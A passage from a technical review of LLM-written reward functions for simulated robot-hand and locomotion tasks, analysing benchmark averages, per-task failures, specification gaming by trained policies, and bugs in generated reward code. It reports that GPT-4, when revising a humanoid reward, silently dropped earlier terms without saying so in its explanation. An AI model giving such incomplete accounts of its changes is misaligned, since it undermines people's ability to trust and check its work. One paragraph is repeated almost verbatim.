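| Anymal | −0.03 + 2.05 = 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 5.89 − 3.01 = 2.88 | 1.72 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| Quadcopter | −0.08 + 1.35 = 1.27 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
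| Total | | 14.94 | 18.37 | 23.01 |
| Average | | 2.13 | 2.62 | 3.29 |

The averages match the published ones. MLREF's 99.7% success rate at opening the cabinet becomes a normalized score of (0.997 − 0.04) / 0.07 = 13.67, which is 59% of MLREF's total.

Other reasonable ways of averaging the same scores produce different winners.

| Average | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
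| All seven tasks, as published | 2.13 | 2.62 | 3.29 | MLREF |
| Without FrankaCabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 | Eureka |
| Each score limited to 0–3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 | Eureka |
| Median task | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.52 | Eureka and RF-Agent |
| FrankaCabinet as a plain success rate | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.48 | MLREF |
| AllegroHand and ShadowHand only | 2.12 | 2.17 | 1.96 | RF-Agent |

Eureka ranks first if the cabinet task is excluded, and also if scores are capped at Eureka's own limit of 3. These are the same result, because all three systems score above 3 on the cabinet task and the cap makes them equal there.

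That is unfair to MLREF, which did much better on the cabinet than Eureka (99.7% against 39.7%). A fairer average would keep this difference without magnifying it, for example by using the plain success rate, which already runs from 0 to 1. MLREF then stays in first place, but its lead over the next system shrinks from 25% to 1%, because most of that lead came from dividing by 0.07.

When the cabinet task is excluded, Eureka's lead over MLREF is smaller than one standard error, even counting only the noise between seeds, so it does not show that Eureka is the better system.

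*MLREF* also misleadingly reports the 25.2% as an improvement in "locomotion", although one of the seven tasks uses a robot arm and two use hands. Without those three, Eureka averages 1.40 and MLREF 1.36. MLREF comes last in the bottom row of the table, which is the relevant one for robot hands. It scores highest on AllegroHand, but large differences between seeds hurt its average on ShadowHand.

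The denominator of 0.07, the gap between the human and sparse scores, is uncertain. Gao and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.08 for the sparse score and 0.07 for the human score, so with five seeds each, the gap has a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing the gap by one standard error would raise MLREF's cabinet score from 13.67 to above 40, and increasing it by the same amount would lower the score to about 8. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because the published scores of 0.04 and 0.11 are consistent with any gap from 0.06 to 0.08. MLREF's seven-task average could therefore be anywhere between 3.05 and 3.60.

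The same task affects the results Gao and colleagues report for their own system, RF-Agent. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averages 2.68 and Eureka 2.00, a lead of 34%. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent still comes first, but its lead shrinks to 12% (1.34 against 1.19). Revolve, a system that evolves a population of reward functions, drops from just above Eureka (2.03) to just below it (1.11).

### Borrowed baselines

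*MLREF* trained its final policies for 20,000 epochs, but the scores it borrows for human-written and sparse rewards come from training at the benchmarks' default lengths, which seem to be much shorter.

Ma and colleagues print training logs with ten readings spread over each whole run. The readings are 300 epochs apart for ShadowHand and 100 apart for Humanoid, which suggests runs of roughly 3,000 and 1,000 epochs. For FrankaCabinet, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum wrote in the post *Task=FrankaCabinet* that the official default in a related NVIDIA repository is 1,500 epochs, and complained that the robot still could not do the task correctly after that many.

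Borrowing these baselines does not change which of the three systems wins on any single task, since all three had the longer training. But it makes the comparison with the human reward less clear, and it may give tasks the wrong weights in the average. Suppose the human reward would reach a success rate of 0.40 on the cabinet after 20,000 epochs, while every other baseline and all three systems' policies stayed the same. The denominator would be 0.36, and MLREF's cabinet score would fall from 13.67 to 2.66. MLREF would still have the highest average, but Eureka would now be second, and MLREF's lead over it would be 11%.

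Measuring the missing baselines for this task would take little compute. In another forum post, *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions*, a user reports that a default FrankaCabinet run takes 20 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card. If that run is 1,500 epochs long, 20,000 epochs would take about four and a half hours, and five seeds for each of the two rewards would take less than two days. The same user could not find FrankaCabinet in the results of the paper that introduced Isaac Gym, so there may be no standard figure for comparison.

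Differences in scoring rules have produced misleading comparisons elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with limited playing time. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL was given its maximum score during training, while DER was given its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER came out far ahead.

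The simplest protection is to rerun the baselines under the new conditions. *RDA*, which tests generated rewards on other benchmarks, gives its sparse baseline the same amount of compute as its own method.

### Averages that resist outliers

Normalized means have the same problem outside reward design. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that normalizing scores by PPO's performance gave a few games great influence over the mean. They recommended normalizing by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. Using the cabinet task's plain success rate in the average follows the same idea.

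They also recommend three tools for studies with only a few runs per task.

**The interquartile mean** pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Seven tasks with five seeds each give 35 runs, so about nine are discarded at each end. All five of MLREF's cabinet runs would be among the highest nine, so the cabinet task would no longer dominate the average. An exact calculation needs the individual runs, which *MLREF* does not report. As a rough substitute, dropping each system's best and worst task leaves averages of 1.77 for Eureka, 1.67 for MLREF and 1.62 for RF-Agent.

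The interquartile mean is robust to outliers because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of runs, but the lowest quarter contains the failures, which an engineer who needs a reliable reward wants to know about. MLREF's interquartile mean would probably exclude its poor ShadowHand runs along with its excellent cabinet runs. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows both ends of the distribution.

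**The probability of improvement** asks how often a run of method X beats a run of method Y on the same task, averaged over M tasks:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) · [P(X₁ > Y₁) + … + P(X_M > Y_M)].

With five seeds per method, each task gives 25 pairs of runs to compare. Only the order within a pair matters, so the comparison requires no human or sparse baseline, and the cabinet task gets exactly one-seventh of the weight. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

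*MLREF* reports means and standard deviations, which can be used to estimate roughly how often a run with its reward beats a run with Eureka's. The estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves, which some clearly do not. It comes to about 57% on the seven Isaac tasks but only about 45% on the ten two-handed tasks, even though MLREF has the higher mean success rate on the two-handed tasks. There, MLREF wins by a lot on a few tasks and loses by a little on most. The better system for two-handed manipulation therefore depends on whether one cares more about the average success rate or the chance of doing better on a randomly chosen task.

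Stratified bootstrap intervals show how much an average could change with other seeds. For each task, a program draws five scores at random from the original five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the average over tasks and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. In tests on Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Studies of generated rewards usually have five runs per task. For a human-normalized average, the program should also redraw the human and sparse runs, because otherwise the interval omits the uncertainty in a denominator such as 0.07.

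### Do papers on generated rewards use these tools?

On the 20 two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues reported the mean, median and interquartile mean, and Eureka beat the human reward on all three. This makes it unlikely that a few tasks produced its advantage. But scores on these tasks are success rates between 0 and 1, so extreme outliers cannot occur. For the nine Isaac tasks, where one score reached 11.98, the paper gives only normalized means.

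Later papers have mostly kept the human-normalized score but not the other tools. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) tests its system on all 29 of Eureka's tasks and six others, and lists four measures: the success rate, the human-normalized score, the number of simulations and the number of calls to the language model. Gao and colleagues and *MLREF*, both from 2026, report means and standard deviations for each task and a plain mean across the Isaac tasks. Neither includes an interquartile mean, a probability of improvement or a bootstrap interval, even though Agarwal and colleagues released a free library, rliable, that computes all three.

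### What a reader needs to check an average

A published average sometimes does not match the scores it summarizes. Gao and colleagues report an average of 0.67 for Revolve with GPT-4o-mini, but the seven task scores in the same row average 1.06. The difference is too large to be rounding, so either the average or one of the scores is probably a misprint. Revolve is about level with Eureka, which has 0.63 in the same table, if its average is 0.67, but well ahead if it is 1.06.

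To check a human-normalized average, a reader needs at least:

- each method's raw score on every task;
- the human and sparse scores for the same tasks, with their standard deviations;
- the training length and scoring rule behind each of these numbers, especially if the baselines come from another paper;
- the exact formula, including any limits on the scores and any tasks left out.

With these, a reader can recompute the average without its most influential task in a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The interquartile mean, the probability of improvement and the bootstrap also require the score of every individual run, which comes to 105 numbers for seven tasks, three methods and five seeds.

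## On which manipulation tasks do generated rewards fail?

Generated rewards rarely fail at turning a cube with one hand. Gao and colleagues ran three search systems, each with two language models, on AllegroHand and ShadowHand, and all 12 averages were higher than the human-written reward's. Most known failures are on the two-handed tasks.

The Eureka paper gives the success rate for each task only in a bar chart, and its text does not name the five two-handed tasks on which the generated rewards did worse than the human-written ones. Later papers report more numbers, but these come from rerunning Eureka with other language models.

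*URDP* (*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*) reports success rates averaged over all 20 tasks. The human rewards averaged 0.459, based on results taken from Eureka's data. A rerun of Eureka with DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.466, and the paper's own system averaged 0.675. The rerun therefore roughly matches the human rewards, but its policies fail more than half the time. The results for individual tasks suggest that this average comes from a mix of solved and unsolved tasks, rather than from 20 tasks that each work about half the time.

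### Where the human reward already works

Gao and colleagues compared Eureka, Revolve and RF-Agent on ten two-handed tasks, running each system with GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidate rewards per task. On GraspAndPlace (putting an object into a bucket), BottleCap and BlockStack, where the human-written reward works well, Eureka and Revolve reached less than half its success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. On tasks where the human-written reward works poorly, such as Kettle and DoorCloseOutward, Gao and colleagues report that all three systems did well, with RF-Agent ahead on most tasks.

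Eureka and Revolve reached less than half the success rate of the human-written reward on GraspAndPlace (putting an object into a bucket), BottleCap and BlockStack, where the human-written reward works well. RF-Agent matched it or did slightly better on these tasks. Gao and colleagues report that all three systems did well on tasks where the human-written reward works poorly, such as Kettle and DoorCloseOutward, with RF-Agent ahead on most of them.

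The meaning of "beating humans" therefore depends on the task. PPO can learn BlockStack from the human reward, so Eureka and Revolve score low there because they fail to find a good reward. The human reward for DoorCloseOutward is a weak baseline, like the one for FrankaCabinet, and beating it does not show that the hands can do the task.

A generated reward can help most when the existing reward doesn't work. Replacing a working reward could mean losing a good controller, but an engineer can avoid this by training a policy on each reward and keeping the better one. This takes little compute compared with a search over 512 candidates.

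Gao and colleagues also note that the tasks where the human reward works well involve smaller objects, such as cubes and bottle caps, while the other tasks involve larger ones, such as kettles and doors. Newer results do not fit the idea that small objects cause Eureka's failures.

### The same ten tasks with a newer model

*MLREF* reports results for the same ten tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rewards. The table shows the average success rate over five seeds and the standard deviation between seeds. It lists the tasks from the highest to the lowest average across the three systems.

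| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BottleCap | 0.994 ± 0.004 | 0.992 ± 0.010 | 0.987 ± 0.012 |
| Over | 0.968 ± 0.007 | 0.985 ± 0.002 | 0.966 ± 0.011 |
| CatchUnderarm | 0.910 ± 0.010 | 0.909 ± 0.016 | 0.871 ± 0.033 |
| SwingCup | 0.945 ± 0.093 | 0.721 ± 0.363 | 0.736 ± 0.294 |
| Kettle | 0.441 ± 0.376 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.901 ± 0.198 |
| CatchAbreast | 0.718 ± 0.066 | 0.657 ± 0.047 | 0.644 ± 0.059 |
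| LiftUnderarm | 0.569 ± 0.465 | 0.512 ± 0.394 | 0.930 ± 0.022 |
| GraspAndPlace | 0.710 ± 0.345 | 0.182 ± 0.130 | 0.475 ± 0.040 |
| DoorCloseOutward | 0.266 ± 0.129 | 0.415 ± 0.265 | 0.256 ± 0.084 |
| BlockStack | 0.116 ± 0.050 | 0.139 ± 0.096 | 0.313 ± 0.244 |

BottleCap, Over and CatchUnderarm are nearly solved, as measured by the benchmark's own tests. Object size does not distinguish the successes from the failures here, since BottleCap involves a small object and DoorCloseOutward a large one.

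All three systems have low average success rates on BlockStack and DoorCloseOutward. In a set of five runs, none can be more than two standard deviations above the average, so on BlockStack the best policy trained on Eureka's reward succeeded at most about 22% of the time, and the best trained on RF-Agent's at most about 33%. For MLREF the limit is 80%, so its reward may have produced one much better policy. On DoorCloseOutward, the limits are about 42% for MLREF, 52% for Eureka and 95% for RF-Agent.

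On LiftUnderarm, where the hands lift a pot by its handles, Eureka's reward may fail in only some training runs. Its scores average 0.569 with a standard deviation of 0.465, almost exactly what three runs at 0.95 and two at zero would give. If that is what happened, an engineer could train five policies and keep one of the good ones. This would not work with Eureka's BlockStack reward, because all five policies are poor.

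Some of the other middling averages may also reflect one run that did much worse than the rest. Four runs at 0.88 and one near zero would produce Eureka's figures on GraspAndPlace. MLREF's figures on Kettle are consistent with four perfect runs and one that succeeded half the time.

GraspAndPlace also shows that a single search is weak evidence of how well a method works. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent matched the human-written reward on this task, while Eureka scored less than half as high. In the newer results, Eureka scored 0.710 and RF-Agent 0.182. The two papers used different language models, numbers of candidates and training lengths, and each final reward came from one search or the best of a few. Any of these factors could have reversed the order.

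Results were unusually consistent on CatchAbreast, in which two side-by-side hands pass an object between them. All three systems scored between 0.64 and 0.72, with little variation between seeds. Eureka scored highest even though its later rounds were much worse than its first, so its best reward probably came from the first round.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, found nearly the same rate on CatchAbreast with a different kind of system, CRWM, which writes rewards for a new task without revising them after training. They prepared it on 14 of the two-handed tasks and tested it on the other six. It reached 0.65 on CatchAbreast, 0.87 on LiftUnderarm, 0.88 on Kettle and 0.92 on CatchOver2Underarm, a throw from an upright hand to one with its palm up. The average over all six tasks was 0.85, so the remaining two must average about 0.89.

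Yang and colleagues also had the same language model write 16 rewards for each task in one pass, without CRWM or any feedback. These rewards had success rates near zero on tasks such as LiftUnderarm and Kettle. It is therefore hard to write a working reward for either task in one pass, but several systems have since found rewards that work on them most of the time.

### Which failures does a better language model remove?

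The clearest failure is on BottleCap, where the success rate fell from 0.987 to 0.041 when *MLREF* replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o and kept everything else the same. The table compares this with BlockStack and includes versions of MLREF without its pool of reusable reward pieces, without reflection and without its method of setting weights.

| System | Language model | BottleCap | BlockStack |
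|---|---|---|---|
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 0.313 ± 0.244 |
| MLREF | GPT-4o | 0.041 ± 0.027 | 0.101 ± 0.042 |
| MLREF without the pool | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.085 ± 0.040 |
| MLREF without reflection | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.639 ± 0.401 | 0.057 ± 0.032 |
| MLREF without weight setting | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.829 ± 0.338 | 0.044 ± 0.025 |
| Eureka | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.994 ± 0.004 | 0.116 ± 0.050 |
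| RF-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.992 ± 0.010 | 0.139 ± 0.096 |

With the newer model, every version solves BottleCap at least most of the time, even those with parts removed. Longer training cannot explain the improvement over GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o version trained its final policies for just as long. On BlockStack, the GPT-4o version scored 0.101, which is close to what Eureka and RF-Agent achieved with the newer model and higher than all three weakened versions of MLREF. The better model therefore removed the failure on BottleCap, but it made little difference on BlockStack without the rest of MLREF, and even the full method averaged only 0.313.

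More attempts can also partly make up for a weaker model. Gao and colleagues ran RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, and it still matched the human reward on BottleCap. RF-Agent had up to 512 candidates, whereas MLREF had 81. If, for example, one candidate in 200 worked and the candidates were independent, the chance of finding a working one would be 33% with 81 candidates and 92% with 512. GPT-4o's 0.041 may therefore only mean that good BottleCap rewards are rare in its output and that this search didn't find one.

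With 512 candidates and GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent matched a human reward that works well on BlockStack, but it scored 0.139 with 80 candidates and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The smaller number of candidates is the most obvious explanation, but the earlier paper's search may have been lucky or the later paper's unlucky. Running RF-Agent with 512 candidates and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does, BlockStack is best described as unsolved by searches of about 80 candidates, not as impossible for generated rewards.

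The human baselines missing from *MLREF* also limit the comparison on BlockStack. The evidence that the human reward works well on this task comes from runs of the default length, so measuring its lead over the newer generated rewards would require longer runs with the human reward too.

Language models have not been compared under equal conditions on DoorCloseOutward. The newer model evidently did not solve the task, and neither did the human-written reward. The results on GraspAndPlace are unclear, because Eureka did well with the newer model but RF-Agent did badly.

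The choice of language model matters less for turning a cube. When Gao and colleagues switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, RF-Agent improved from 22.52 to 24.04 consecutive targets on AllegroHand and from 13.13 to 14.09 on ShadowHand, while Revolve dropped from 10.61 to 9.02 on ShadowHand. Eureka's large gain on AllegroHand is the exception, but its reward from GPT-4o-mini already beat the human-written one.

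Ma and colleagues report in their main text that GPT-3.5 reached human-level results on most Isaac tasks, but their appendix makes a similar claim about "the dexterous manipulation tasks", so it is unclear whether the test included any two-handed tasks. If it did, the result would be hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o score on BottleCap, since GPT-4o is newer and stronger than GPT-3.5. There is no conflict if the test covered only the Isaac tasks, because a weak model seems to be enough for the cube-turning tasks among them.

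### Why did pen spinning need two stages of training?

Pen spinning is Eureka's most famous success, but policies trained only on the spin, or only on turning the pen to random orientations, failed to complete a single cycle. A policy had to train on the random orientations first and then on the spin.

Ma and colleagues define a spin as a fixed sequence of target poses. When the pen gets close enough to one pose, the next becomes the target. Reaching all of them in a row completes one cycle, and the sequence repeats until the episode ends. With both stages of training, they produced policies for several spinning patterns without changing the simulator's physics.

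Practice on random orientations may not have been enough because the chance of failure grows with each pose in a sequence. If a cycle had eight poses and the policy reached each one half the time, it would complete one cycle in 256. A policy that starts from scratch has a worse problem, because it cannot practise the second pose until it can reach the first.

The reward stayed the same between the two stages, so whether it worked depended on what the policy could already do. This matters for Eureka's search because it trains a policy from scratch for each candidate reward. If none of those policies completed a cycle, a score that counted cycles would be zero for every candidate and could not identify the best one. Ma and colleagues avoided this by searching for a reward on the easier task of turning the pen to random orientations. People chose that task and specified the poses of the spin,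 so the demonstration depended on human planning as well as on a generated reward.

A similar approach might help with BlockStack. A policy could first learn to bring one block to its goal, then continue training on the whole task. *MLREF* trained every final policy from scratch, so its low BlockStack scores do not show how well the same rewards would work after a simpler first stage.

### What do the hard tasks have in common?

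It may be too simple to say that generated rewards fail on tasks that have several stages, require precise placement and are hard to complete by accident. The table compares these features across eight of the ten tasks, using Ma and colleagues' published success tests and the range of averages from the newer results.

| Task | What the hands must do first | Tolerance of the success test | Success rates |
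|---|---|---|---|
| BlockStack | Get hold of two blocks | 7 cm for each block, 3 cm for one block's height | 0.12–0.31 |
| DoorCloseOutward | Catch the door handles | Handles less than 50 cm apart | 0.26–0.42 |
| GraspAndPlace | Pick up the object | 20 cm from the bucket | 0.18–0.71 |
| LiftUnderarm | Grip both handles of a pot | 5 cm | 0.51–0.93 |
| Kettle | Grip the kettle and the bucket | 5 cm | 0.44–1.00 |
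| CatchUnderarm | Hold the object that is to be thrown | 3 cm | 0.87–0.91 |
| Over | Hold an object that falls towards the hand | 3 cm | 0.97–0.99 |
| BottleCap | Hold the bottle and grip its cap | Cap more than 3 cm away | 0.99 |

The need for precise placement explains little about which tasks fail. The throwing tasks, Over and CatchUnderarm, have a tolerance of 3 cm, yet policies succeed about nine times in ten or more. Two of the three hardest tasks are much more lenient. GraspAndPlace allows 20 cm, and DoorCloseOutward only requires the two handles to come within half a metre of each other. The third, BlockStack, has a demanding position test, but its tolerances are no tighter than those for throwing.

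Success by chance is rare on almost all of these tasks, including the ones that generated rewards solve. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, policies trained only on the success test had an average success rate of 0.054 over the 20 two-handed tasks, so at most two tasks can have had a rate above one half. PPO therefore usually needs a shaped reward, but this does not distinguish BlockStack from BottleCap. Smaller differences in chance success might still matter. For example, a random movement could knock a cap loose more easily than it could stack two blocks, but an average over 20 tasks cannot show this.

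The need to grasp something before making progress fits the results better. The three hardest tasks all require it, while in the throwing tasks the object starts in or near the hand. According to the benchmark's description, DoorCloseOutward is relatively difficult because pushing is not enough and a hand has to catch the handle. But BottleCap, Kettle and LiftUnderarm also need a grip, and at least one system does well on each of them. Having several stages may make a task harder, but it doesn't make it unsolvable, since a simple human reward apparently works on BlockStack, which has at least as many stages as any of the others.

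The evidence that each task is hard also varies in strength. For BlockStack, it comes from seven final rewards, counting the altered versions of MLREF, and none averaged above 0.32. DoorCloseOutward has only three, and GPT-4o-mini's results were apparently better than the human reward's. Its instruction also describes the opposite of the task's name, so some of the difficulty may come from the wording. The three rewards for GraspAndPlace had such different results that one more search could change the task's place in the table.

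Any pattern found after seeing ten results may be a coincidence. The other ten two-handed tasks could be used to test it. TwoCatchUnderarm, for example, requires two throws at once, and the two distances from the targets must add up to less than 6 cm. If precision is what makes a task hard, success rates on TwoCatchUnderarm should be well below those on CatchUnderarm.

DoorCloseInward and DoorCloseOutward allow an even closer comparison. They have the same printed success test, and their instructions contain the same mistake, but the hands can complete DoorCloseInward by pushing, while DoorCloseOutward requires them to catch a handle. Running the same search several times on both tasks would show how much harder this requirement makes the task.

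## Why do generated rewards fail?

Some generated rewards fail because the policy never starts learning, and others because it learns to collect reward without doing the task. Yang and colleagues counted both kinds of failure among the rewards that Eureka and URDP (*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*) wrote for the 20 two-handed tasks.

| System | Optimization collapse: reward and success both stay near zero | Specification gaming: high reward, but the policy fails at the task |
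|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

Almost a third of Eureka's rewards failed in one of these ways. The search can usually discard them, because a policy that fails at the task gets a low task score however much reward it collects. If each candidate had a 31.6% chance of failing, independently of the others, all 16 candidates in a batch would fail about once in 100 million batches. But the failures probably cluster on hard tasks such as LiftUnderarm.

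### Rewarding the speed of a lift

On LiftUnderarm, the pot-lifting task, a language model may include a plausible term that rewards the pot's lifting speed. Yang and colleagues show training curves for a reward with this term, and both total reward and success rate stay near zero. Both rise without the term.

This comparison is shown as curves rather than success rates. CRWM reaches a success rate of 0.87 on this task, while unguided rewards have a near-zero rate. That gap does not measure the effect of the speed term alone, because CRWM's guidance can change many parts of a reward.

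Yang and colleagues call lifting speed a spurious correlate of success, and explain the collapse by the noise it adds to learning. The noise is a better explanation than the label. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so if downward motion counts as negative, the speed term adds up over an episode to the height the pot has gained. Apart from discounting, that is potential-based shaping with height as the potential, just like the term in OpenAI's cube reward for turning towards the target. It should leave the best policy almost unchanged. (If the term ignores direction, shaking the pot up and down earns reward, and the term is bad in itself.)

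Noise could still make such a term useless in practice. Suppose the simulator runs 60 steps per second and a finger knocks the pot up by one millimetre in a single step. The measured speed is 0.06 metres per second, compared with 0.15 metres per second for a steady lift of 30 centimetres in two seconds. Before the hands have a grip, nearly all the measured speed comes from knocks like this, which give PPO little information about how to lift a pot.

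### Scissors held slightly open

In the Scissors task, two hands must open a pair of scissors. Yang and colleagues describe a generated reward that included a term for the scissors being open. The policy learned to hold them slightly open and collect this reward at every step without finishing the task. In the training curves for this kind of failure, reward climbs while the success rate stays low. After the misleading term is removed, reward and success rate rise together.

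Even if opening the scissors further would have earned more reward, the policy may have stopped there because trying risked dropping them. Suppose slightly open scissors earn 0.2 per step, fully open ones earn 1, and dropped ones earn nothing. With 100 steps left, holding still yields 20. Trying to open them fully yields 100 if it works and nothing if the hands lose their grip, so it has the higher expected reward only if it works more than a fifth of the time. Early in training it probably doesn't, so PPO makes the attempt less likely and the policy gets less practice at it.

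Rewarding increases in the opening, rather than the opening itself, would remove this incentive. Holding still would then earn zero reward, or a slightly negative reward with a discount factor.

People who write rewards by hand face the same problem. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a human-written reward for two-handed tasks that counts progress towards the goal only once the object is above a set height, so pushing it along the table earns no reward. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of published code, describes a similar fix in DexPoint, another robot-hand project. DexPoint's reward includes a bonus for lifting an object two centimetres, which blocks one way of exploiting the height reward with objects that have no flat surface to rest on.

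### Reading the ShadowHand rewards line by line

A reward function can also behave differently from the language model's description of it. Finding such errors requires reading the code, and little of Eureka's generated reward code is available. Ma and colleagues wrote that they were committed to releasing the generated reward functions, but according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the code repository contains none of them. The main evidence is therefore the examples in the Eureka paper, which may not be typical. The analysis below is based on reading those examples, not running them.

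The first ShadowHand example has a single term, for how well the cube's orientation matches the target. The code multiplies the four numbers of the cube's quaternion by the target's, adds up the products to get s, and computes

exp(−20 · |s − 1| / 2), which equals exp(−10 · (1 − s)).

A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but they give s opposite signs and lead to completely different rewards.

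| Rotation error | Term if s is positive | Term if s is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 0.000000003 |
| 90° | 0.05 | 0.00000004 |
| 180° | 0.00005 (s = 0) | 0.00005 (s = 0) |

The code takes the absolute value of s − 1, which is never positive, when it should take the absolute value of s. As a result, when s is negative, a perfectly aligned cube gets almost no reward, and turning it away from the target slightly raises the reward. Always choosing the quaternion whose first component is positive would not prevent this, because two cubes turned 170 degrees in opposite directions about the same axis are only 20 degrees apart but give an s of −0.98.

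How much this matters depends on how often s is negative during training, which the paper does not report. PPO still learned a useful policy, which reached about nine targets in a row. The usual formula for rotation error ignores the sign of s, so a hand can reach a target and score a success even when this term adds no reward.

The code also defines a variable called rotation_temp, with a comment that it scales the rotation reward, but never uses it. Eureka's prompt asks for a named temperature in every transformed term, but the formula uses a separate number, 20, instead. Changing rotation_temp in a later revision would therefore not affect the reward.

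In the next round, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the rotation speed w is above 5, presumably in radians per second, the code subtracts

exp(−10 · (w − 5)).

| Rotation speed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 |
| Just above 5 | Almost 1 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The penalty is largest just above the threshold and nearly zero at 6, so it penalizes moderate spin more than fast spin. A decreasing exponential works as a reward for keeping a quantity small. To penalize fast spin, the code should have subtracted 1 − exp(−10 · (w − 5)). The reward in the paper's main illustration has the same error with different numbers. Eureka's prompt recommends exponentials, which may be why GPT-4 used one here.

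The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but this gain may be noise, and the penalty may have had no effect. In later reruns of Eureka on this task, scores had a standard deviation of about 1 across seeds, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the gain of 1.14.

### More code that misses its purpose

Ma and colleagues print a generated reward for PushBlock as an example of clean, interpretable code. The task has two blocks and two goals, but the reward takes the position of a single object and measures its distance to both the left goal and the right goal. One object cannot be in both places, and the reward leaves out the second block. The human-written reward is much messier, with whole lines commented out, but it measures the left block against the left goal and the right block against the right goal.

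In another example, GPT-4 wrote a jumping penalty for a simulated humanoid without fingered hands. The penalty was supposed to count the feet off the ground, but the code checks whether entries 54 and 55 of the policy's input are exactly zero. According to the paper's observation code, those entries hold the forces on the first two joints in the robot's list, and the force sensors come 21 places later. The code also sums the count over all the simulated robots and subtracts the total from each one's reward, so a robot that jumps is penalized hardly more than one that doesn't. After the next round, the person giving feedback reported that the humanoid was hopping on one foot, as one might expect if the penalty did nothing.

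None of these errors crashes the program. Researchers can catch them by reading the code or by evaluating each reward term on a few states where the right answer is obvious, such as an aligned cube or a fast-spinning one.

### Terms on the wrong scale

Even a correct term can be too small or too large to help. The PushBlock reward uses exp(−0.5 · distance) for each goal, with distance in metres. Moving the object the last half metre to a goal raises that goal's term only from 0.78 to 1, and a weight of 0.25 reduces the gain to 0.06. If the two goals are 40 centimetres apart, leaving the object halfway between them earns only 0.002 less per step than moving it to one of them. The high constant part of the reward does no harm, because PPO compares the reward that follows each action with a predicted reward, but differences this small are easily lost in the noise.

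A term can also grow so large that the others hardly matter. In another of the humanoid rewards, the speed term was the exponential of forward speed and the posture term was the exponential of torso height. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 235, while the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little effect and that it would balance the two. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials. The speed term then reached only about 3, but the variation in the posture term also shrank, from 0.3 to about 0.01. The task score still rose from 3.79 to 4.37, again with one training run each.

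Bad scaling doesn't always ruin a reward. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet with a robot arm includes the term exp(20 · opening), with the opening in metres. It equals 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 when the drawer is open far enough to count as a success, while neither of the two terms for reaching the handle ever exceeds 1. The reward still had a human-normalized score of 11.98. A very large term may do little damage if it measures the task itself.

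*Text2Touch* (2025) reports a scaling problem in training robot hands to turn a held object by touch. It describes Eureka as adding a fixed success bonus to the generated reward. Generated rewards vary widely in size, so no single bonus suits them all. A bonus of 5 equals 50 steps of reward if the generated reward is about 0.1 per step, but only half a step if it is about 10, which gives little incentive to finish the task. *Text2Touch* has the language model scale the success bonus and a penalty for ending an episode early. In its experiments, no generated reward led to success without this change.

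### How a useful term gets lost

Because Eureka's prompt contains no older rewards than the one under revision, a useful term that one revision omits can disappear for good.

Ma and colleagues give an example of this from the humanoid task, in an experiment where a person gave written feedback on one reward function at a time. After the person complained that the robot was walking like a duck, GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height. The person then complained about hopping. GPT-4 revised the reward function to address the hopping but removed both earlier additions without mentioning this in its explanation. When the person asked for the penalty back, GPT-4 restored it, but not the reward for height.

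In an ordinary Eureka search, nobody reads the code between rounds. Some of the 16 candidates in each round will probably keep a useful reward term, but if the winner lacks it, all later revisions start without it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains that the R\* system can copy a term from an archived reward into a new one.

### Are the rewards "counter to human intuition"?

Ma and colleagues suggest that some of Eureka's rewards work well because they follow principles that may "run counter to human intuition". They base this on the linear (Pearson) correlation between Eureka's rewards and human-written ones, which is mostly weak, sometimes negative and generally lower on harder tasks. They attribute the lower correlation on harder tasks to human rewards being further from optimal there, which leaves more room for different and better ones.

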